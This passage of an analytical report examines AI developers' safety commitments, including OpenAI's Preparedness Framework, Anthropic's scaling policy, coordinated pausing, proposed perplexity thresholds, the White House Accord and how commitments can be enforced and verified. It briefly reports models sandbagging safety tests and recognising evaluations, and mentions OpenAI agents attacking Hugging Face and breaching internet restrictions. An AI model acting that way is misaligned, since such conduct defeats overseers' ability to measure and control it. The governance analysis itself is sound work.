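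OpenAI's promise in its Charter combines both kinds of condition, since the rival must be careful and close to AGI. The idea makes sense, because a leader without a competitor close behind can take its time. But the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and doesn't name anyone to estimate the rival's chance of success or decide whether it is careful enough. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic qualified in late 2026, and OpenAI could technically keep its promise by never deciding that a rival qualifies.

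The promise may also have lapsed. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The principles that Altman (2026) published in April, in *Our principles*, do not include it. He wrote there only that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the Charter was still on the company's website in June, so rivals can't be sure whether the promise still holds and can't safely plan around it.

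OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets much more precise capability conditions. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two levels of danger, High and Critical, for each. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which company leadership can accept or reject under a board committee's oversight.

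Even a precise trigger can come too late. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains this for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations of models before meeting this test. The other test, having a superhuman AI research scientist, could be met sooner, but OpenAI would need to recognise that it had one.

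A model reached one of the Critical levels in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the company's model Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The condition had already had some effect in August, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra was at this level. The company held up many research projects involving Astra or cyber capabilities until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was also rewriting the framework, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The changes OpenAI described were towards more caution, but a company that sets, measures and can rewrite its own threshold could also loosen it just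 as it starts to restrict what the company can do.

#### Conditions that lower caution

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to the framework under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the clause from critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks.

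Unlike the Charter's condition, which makes OpenAI more careful when a rival is careful, this one allows OpenAI to be less careful when a rival is careless. The argument for it is strongest for misuse, because if anyone can use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, OpenAI's safeguards stop only the attackers who don't know about that model. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a rival running a badly controlled model doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to do the same.

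If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the rest to weaken their safeguards. Suppose that five developers have safeguards at level 10 on some scale, and a sixth releases a dangerous model at level 4. If the five only have to stay above the sixth, they can all drop to 5. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each of the five could argue that its own change adds little to a danger that already exists, even though the combined increase may be substantial.

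Anthropic has also made its commitments depend more on what its competitors do. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. A later version included a clause resembling OpenAI's, under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, in force since February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

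This condition requires less caution than Anthropic's 2023 promise did, even though Anthropic may slow down when it is ahead. It is also weakest in a close race. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and regards any lead above two months as significant. If its rivals keep up their pace while it is stopped, it can pause for one month before the condition no longer applies. If the leading developers are only weeks apart, none of them has to pause, however dangerous the models are.

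| Clause | Condition | Consequence | Effect on caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI stops competing and assists it | Raises it |
| Preparedness Framework, Critical level | OpenAI's own model reaches the level | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Raises it |
| Preparedness Framework, rivals' conduct | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements | Lowers it |
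| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | It no longer promises to pause | Lowers it |

Some conditions that let a developer relax its commitments can be useful. If a developer promises to hold back only while a rival does, the rival may hold back to avoid losing that restraint, which matters for how members can check one another. This works only if the rival knows exactly what it must do to get that restraint back, so a clause on rivals' conduct would be more useful if it stated when the original requirements return.

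### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme that combines both kinds of condition. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

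Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor, and all of them pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

If each developer makes its promise alone, the one that tests most thoroughly is the most likely to have to stop, so it has a motive to test less thoroughly. It loses less by finding a reason to stop if its rivals must stop too. A shared auditor also helps, because developers no longer evaluate their own models. When OpenAI decided that the model Astra was at its Critical level, no agreement between the companies required the others to pause related work. A commitment binding all of them would have required this, provided that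 the agreed conditions covered Astra's abilities.

However, false alarms cause more disruption when one developer's failed test makes the others pause too. Suppose a test wrongly fails a safe model 2% of the time and each developer tests five models a year. A developer that pauses only for its own failures has about a 10% chance of a needless pause each year. If six developers all pause whenever any of them has a failure, the chance rises to about 45%. They could require a second test before the others pause, but this would delay their response to a real danger.

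Alaga and Schuett thought the idea was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law. The second version raises the antitrust problem most directly, because competitors would agree with one another to limit what they produce. A legal requirement would largely avoid this problem, but legislators would have to act first.

### OpenAI's threshold proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers share capability thresholds. Pachocki set out the technical case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman proposed two principles on 30 November. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise over time. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

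#### Perplexity

OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen before. A lower score means better predictions.

Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before it saw them. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the right token, and perplexity is 1 divided by that number, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

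For a text of N tokens, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of this number, log-perplexity, which is about 1.39 in the first example and 0.69 in the second.

Pachocki links the scores of OpenAI's models to abilities that appeared with them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the scores using the formula.

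| Model | What Pachocki associates with it | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A recent model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Future models | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

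Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, but they can track its perplexity during training and stop partway. Ordinary tests also become less useful as models come to answer nearly everything correctly. And perplexity measures progress in the same way whether people or AI systems did the research, which matters if recursive self-improvement speeds up. Pachocki thinks AI might conceivably produce many rapid advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027.

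The table also shows why any limit would be partly a guess. Pachocki concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

#### Monitorability and the missing details

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which roughly means how well people can observe a model's reasoning and behaviour to notice if something is wrong. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to the present method.

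OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be. Pachocki gave no limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is only his forecast of where new abilities may appear. His example of a milestone doesn't specify how good the new monitoring must be. The 30 November post also doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, as InfoCom notes. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

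A finished clause might read (with invented numbers): "No member trains a model below 0.70 on the agreed test until an outside assessor confirms that monitors catch 99% of deliberately planted misbehaviour." A developer could tell whether it had broken such a promise. The present proposal does not yet contain a commitment specific enough to break.

Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was in one respect more specific. It suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new organisation. It also predicted that the most advanced projects would eventually need an international authority with the power to inspect systems and require audits. An annual limit would restrain developers all the time, whereas the new thresholds would let them advance at any rate until they reached the next one,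 and they might all reach it at about the same time.

In fairness, the November posts are an opening offer, and a precise number from one company might have looked like an attempt to set the rules in its own favour. OpenAI also gave something up by publishing its scores, because competitors can now see where it stands.

### Staying above the limit

A developer usually wants a test to show that its model is good. But if low perplexity triggers restrictions, the developer gains by making a powerful model look worse at predicting text than it is.

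A developer could make its model look further from the limit without falsifying anything. If the model's total log-perplexity on a passage is 80 and the developer's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, the average is 0.80 per token. If the software splits the same passage into 80 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that developers may need to measure errors per byte of text, which would remove this loophole. The choice of text also affects the score. OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own internal code, and a developer whose models had learned less code would look further from the limit than it was.

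The most serious gap is that perplexity doesn't reflect what developers do to a model after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, differ little on OpenAI's own graph. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could still have built GPT-5.2. Such a limit might therefore push them towards progress that it doesn't measure.

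Another problem arises at the low end of the scale. No model can predict a text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity near that floor to bring large gains in ability. If he is right, evenly spaced limits, say at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, would allow larger and larger gains in ability from one limit to the next.

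Using other tests alongside perplexity could help a good deal, depending on how developers combine them. To avoid a stop, a developer would have to manipulate every test if any one result can stop a training run, but only one test if all of them must agree. The model itself may also distort the results by sandbagging, which the Preparedness Framework describes as doing worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI suggests finding a way to draw out the model's full ability, or else assuming a high estimate of it.

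InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores. Microsoft showed that companies can be compared by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, measured on OpenAI's test text split into tokens the same way. But Microsoft had access to that text, which Suleyman called a special case. To compare every developer, a body would need a common text that none of them had trained on, kept secret by someone other than the developers.

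### Waiting for someone else

Conduct conditions let every developer say truthfully that it is ready to slow down as soon as the others are. In the example with (2, 2, 2), all three can say this for years while they race. Developers avoid this when they take precautions that don't depend on any rival. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI now prepares a written safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to increase a model's abilities significantly. Anthropic has its waiting period before new models help build their successors.

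Public support for pacing is not itself a first step. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's IPO filing said Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers may have wanted that sentence for reasons unrelated to safety, but a rival waiting for Anthropic to act first would still have reason not to count Amodei's essay as acting. Anthropic's delayed training run is better evidence that it has acted.

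OpenAI's post of 30 November ends with a promise that has no conduct condition. The company says it would rather not build superintelligence if the only way to build it meant people losing control. The problem is the capability condition, because there is no test for when people are losing control, and a developer under pressure could always conclude that they aren't yet.

A developer can limit what it loses by going first if it gives its restraint an end date. It could hold back for 60 days and offer to continue if one other developer joins by then. If k is (1, 1, 2), A's temporary step brings in B, and together they bring in C, so A's own requirement is met before the 60 days are over. If k is (2, 2, 2), neither B nor C joins, but A has lost only two months. OpenAI's September pause could have served as this kind of offer if OpenAI had announced that it would continue should others join.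 But OpenAI made the end of the pause depend only on its own defences, so a competitor could not extend it by pausing too.

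## What makes a commitment hold

A commitment is binding if someone other than its maker can impose a consequence for breaking it. A developer can promise to stop training if a model meets a precise condition, and still carry on when one does. The consequences it then faces depend on other people, such as its rivals, staff, customers and regulators.

### From declarations to treaties

Commitments take five main forms, which run here from the least formal to the most formal:

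| Form | Example | Who can impose what |
|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | The Paris Declaration of November 2026 | Anyone can criticise the signatory, leave its staff or stop buying from it |
| Published company policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The same people can do the same things, and a consumer agency or investors may go to court if the policy misled people |
| Contract or membership rule | The Bangladesh factory-safety Accord of 2013 | Another party can sue or demand arbitration, and a membership body can fine, suspend or expel |
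| Statute | California's SB 53 | A public authority can seek fines and, under some laws, take a product off the market |
| Treaty | The Montreal Protocol | Other member states can withdraw benefits such as trade, but a court can rule only if the states have accepted its authority |

A less formal commitment can be stronger than a more formal one. A treaty binds states, so it reaches a developer only if the developer's government passes a law or gives an order. A company that breaks a contract with a good arbitration clause can face consequences much sooner.

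In the Paris Declaration, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised common technical standards, some independent testing and early warnings. The companies also promised to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) opens with the signatories' "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI. If a company kept a malfunctioning system running, the other signatories could protest, but BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

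OpenAI's board can discipline managers who ignore the company's published policy, the Preparedness Framework, but a company enforcing its own promise does not make that promise binding. Laws against misleading consumers and investors give outsiders some power over published policies, which may explain the disclaimer in Anthropic's IPO filing about Amodei's call for pacing.

People often call a promise "binding" to mean either that a court could enforce it or that its maker will keep it. A promise can have one of these properties without the other. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had a legal duty to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Its emissions rose instead, and in 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving the treaty and faced no penalty.

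In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they understood the risks. Nobody could punish a laboratory that went ahead, yet by most accounts every laboratory waited until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules. The pause probably held partly because it was short and no one had billions of dollars at stake.

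### Must voluntary agreements fail?

A sceptic can argue that voluntary agreements to slow down have to fail:

1. Each member does better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it.
2. Nobody imposes a punishment that outweighs what a member gains by breaking it.
3. Members know this and act on it.
4. Therefore, members break the agreement.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that voluntary agreements can work has to reject a premise.

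In the assurance game, a joint promise to hold back is self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it as long as the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, members do gain from a breach, but their rivals can punish them if they expect to meet again. Suppose that A and B play the game once for each generation of models, and both hold back until one of them races. After that, both race in every round. If B breaks the agreement, it gets 4 instead of 3 once, then 2 instead of 3 in each later round. It gains 1 immediately and loses 1 per round afterwards. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. B can then expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds, so it has no reason to break the agreement if

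δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made this idea famous as "the shadow of the future." For a commitment to hold, a party must value the future more when it would gain more from a breach. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, B would gain 7 from a breach, and δ would need to be at least 7/8.

Recursive self-improvement could increase the gain from breaking a commitment and make later retaliation less of a deterrent. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little to fear from what its rivals do afterward. A voluntary agreement could therefore hold for years and fail when the danger is greatest. Rivals would retaliate by racing, which is what they were trying to avoid, so a developer may doubt that they would go through with it. They could instead stop sharing information about security flaws with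 the offender, but that would make its models easier to attack.

Staff can punish a company too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he regained his job within a week. However, they were not enforcing a safety promise, and many of them held shares whose value depended on the outcome. Large customers can write a developer's promise into their own contracts and sue if the developer breaks it. Both staff and customers have to learn of a breach before they can respond to it.

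People don't always do what would gain them the most. In Ostrom's experiments, groups did much better after talking, even when nobody could enforce what they had agreed to.

The sceptic's argument therefore does not hold for all voluntary agreements. It is most convincing when a breach is secret and the gain from it is enormous. A hidden training run fits this description much better than a refusal to admit outside evaluators, which everyone would notice.

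### What binding terms cost

Stronger punishments seem an obvious remedy, but companies think about the punishment when they decide whether to sign.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most of their treaties because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had concluded from this compliance that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that deeper agreements need stronger punishments because members gain more by cheating.

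That is a case for enforcement, but it also suggests why enforceable agreements can end up small or shallow. A member that doubts it can keep a demanding promise will stay out, or bargain for an easier one. Suppose six developers are negotiating a minimum testing period before each release. The longest enforceable periods that they would accept are 90, 60, 45, 30, 14 and 7 days, and a developer that doesn't sign does no testing:

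| Binding period | Developers that sign | Total days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 | 90 |
| 60 days | 2 | 120 |
| 45 days | 3 | 135 |
| 30 days | 4 | 120 |
| 14 days | 5 | 70 |
| 7 days | 6 | 42 |

A 45-day rule produces more testing than any other rule. But if all six developers signed a voluntary 60-day target, they would do more testing in total even if they fell far short of it, provided they averaged more than 22.5 days each.

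However, if one careless release could cause a catastrophe, how much the least careful developer tests may matter more than the total amount of testing. The 45-day rule doesn't bind three of the six developers, and only the 7-day rule binds them all. A voluntary target doesn't solve this either, since the developers that would refuse a binding rule would probably ignore the target.

Dropping enforcement doesn't guarantee wide membership. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris Declaration when BetaKit reported on it.

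### How AI companies have kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. They promised, among other things, to test their models by having people attack them, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it.

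In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53.3%. OpenAI met 25, Anthropic 24 and Apple only 4. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Eleven published no evidence at all of the promised protection for model weights, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. The average score for protecting weights was 17%. (The paper also prints 22.9%, which is higher than its own company scores allow.)

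These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company may guard its weights well but say little about it, partly because the details could help a thief. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make any. Nobody knows, either, what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. By the standard of Downs and his colleagues, a promise to describe a product's abilities is so shallow that we learn little from full compliance with it.

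The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% on the White House commitments, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum's technical work may have contributed to its members' higher scores. But they also build the most capable models, and the commitments suited them better than companies that mostly use other people's models. Wang and colleagues considered it a basic flaw in the design that nobody was assigned to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

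A second set of promises followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Publishing a framework is about the easiest of these promises to keep. Yet eight of the 20 companies had not done so by late 2025, including the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

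In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores are natural for a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so the companies could have done much better without inventing new practices.

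The grades concern what companies promised. It is harder to establish whether they kept their promises, because Stelling and colleagues found much of the wording too vague to tell. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests a remedy: a company or a hired firm could first turn each promise into specific controls, which an outside reviewer could then check. If reviewers grade the original wording directly, the result depends heavily on how they interpret it.

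### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence", with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways;
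- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They did not agree to limit the speed of development or to stop training if an auditor finds a serious fault.

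Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for breaches, as MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and testing method. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies can "define what counts as safety", MercoPress reports.

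The Accord may still have some binding force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that, because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break them. In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its published privacy promises. Facebook settled and accepted an order, and in 2019, eight years after the accusation, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Besides the possible delay, the FTC would find it harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word used in the Accord, than that a company had shared data it had promised to keep private.

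Keeping the Accord may carry legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on pacing, and that the regular meetings could raise similar concerns. The law firm adds that many developers already have internal safety teams, so that part of the Accord requires little change. The promise of an outside auditor is more substantial and fills part of the gap that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. But the auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and the Accord does not require the company to publish the findings.

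CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists some dates that the companies and the administration set on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is weaker for the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to have review compliance by the January date. Even so, the deadlines make the Accord easier to test, because from January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

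The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, according to *EUA*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. Neither Nvidia nor Musk's company was among the Forum's six members in June.

### Chemicals, nuclear power and clothing

Other industries have tried similar agreements for much longer. The trade association of American chemical manufacturers adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt the programme's codes of practice, but in the programme's first decade the association did not require outside inspections and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

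Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared toxic emissions from the plants of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for size and line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers had also been more likely to join, perhaps because a good reputation was more useful to them.

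The programme appears to have done better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it made accidents at members' plants roughly two-thirds less likely. A plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts publicity, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If this carries over to AI, voluntary promises will work better against failures that immediately embarrass a developer than against risks it can pass on to the public.

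American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but its president presents them to a gathering of the industry's chief executives, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Plants with better grades also pay less for insurance.

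INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. In 1987 the Commission closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Commission tightened its own rules in the same period.

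The clothing industry allows a more direct comparison of binding and voluntary agreements. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, mostly garment workers. Over 200 companies, most of them European, joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, an agreement with two international trade union federations. The companies promised to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs and to help ensure that factories could afford them. The unions could take a company to arbitration and enforce the award in its home courts. They brought two cases in 2016, and both companies settled, one of them for $2.3 million.

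Walmart, Gap and other North American companies objected to this legal exposure and set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no such right. The binding terms did reduce membership, but the Alliance's factories also became safer. By the end of 2018, each programme reported that its factories had completed roughly 90% of the repairs inspectors had called for.

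This makes the case for binding terms weaker than it first looks, though the comparison is imperfect. Many factories supplied companies in both programmes, so the Accord's inspectors were pressing some of the same owners. The Alliance also wasn't voluntary for factories, because one that refused repairs lost its orders from every member. The unions' right to arbitration may have mattered more for keeping the companies committed. The Alliance closed in 2018, whereas companies and unions renewed the Accord and later extended the model to Pakistan.

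INPO and both Bangladesh programmes sent inspectors to every site, and each was backed by someone who could impose serious penalties. AI developers are beginning to copy the inspections. Amodei writes that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and under the White House Accord every signatory should soon have an auditor. But American developers mostly don't face serious penalties for breaking their commitments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes giving the government the power to block a dangerous model's release, modelled on aviation regulation. This would back the voluntary promises with something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

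AI developers also compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators did. In INPO's early years, most electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so helping another company run its plant well did not hurt their own business. They also knew that one more accident could close all their plants, which is what Rees meant by "hostages". AI developers are partly in that position, since a disaster at one company would lead to regulation of the rest, but a developer that is about to overtake its rivals may accept that risk.

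Large cloud providers might be able to enforce commitments as the clothing buyers did, by refusing customers that failed an audit. A small developer would then have to comply, but the threat would not work on Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

### When the law takes over a promise

A legislature can add penalties for breaking promises that companies have already made. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

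The voluntary promise made in Seoul is now a legal duty in California under SB 53, but each company still writes its own framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that no longer wants to follow its framework can therefore comply with the law by changing the framework first. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

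New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Rules like these could make the White House Accord's term "independent external auditor" more concrete.

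The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public or the economy, whether or not they have promised to. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act to sell in Europe. A statute can therefore set demanding terms and still bind the companies that dislike them, which a voluntary body cannot do.

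The fines also differ greatly in size. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Suppose that delaying a model until it met the rules would cost such a company $500 million. A single Californian fine would barely affect its decision. The maximum European fine would exceed the cost of the delay if the company were certain to be caught, but if regulators caught only one breach in four, the expected fine would fall to $375 million, and breaking the rules would cost less than the delay.

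## How members can check one another

A penalty deters a developer only if it expects someone to notice the breach. Verification lets members or outsiders find out whether a developer is keeping its commitments. Some commitments are far easier to verify than others. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but using a model to help write its successor leaves almost no trace outside the company.

### What members need to see

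A pacing agreement could cover at least five things, listed here from the most visible to the least:

| Subject of the promise | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large data centres, their power supply and some chip orders | Rented or smuggled chips, and what any of the chips are doing |
| Safeguards | How a released model responds when someone attacks it | Protection of unreleased models and of model weights |
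| Incidents | Harm to other people, if they notice it and trace it | Failures that stay inside the company |
| Training runs | The finished model, often months later | When a run started, how large it is and why it stopped |
| Internal deployment | Very little | Which models the company's own researchers use, and for what |

The order is approximate, especially for incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems several days before OpenAI established that its own agents had carried it out. But outsiders might never have learned of September's breach of OpenAI's internet restrictions if the company had not disclosed it.

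Internal deployment is the hardest activity to observe, and it matters most for recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic ended its 14-day waiting period for a new model after a week, no rival could tell. A limit based on perplexity would have a similar problem, because the score appears only in the developer's training records.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that a developer gains G by cheating if nobody detects it and loses L if somebody does. Let p be the chance of detection. On average, cheating brings the developer

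(1 − p)G − pL.

If keeping the promise brings it 0, the developer has no reason to cheat when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means

p > G/(G + L).

With a gain of 10, the necessary chance of detection depends on the loss as follows:

| Loss if detected (L) | Detection must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 30 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

The condition in the last row cannot be met. Even with a 99% chance of detection, the developer would gain 0.1 on average and risk nothing. Inspections without consequences therefore don't deter a developer that cares only about gains and losses.

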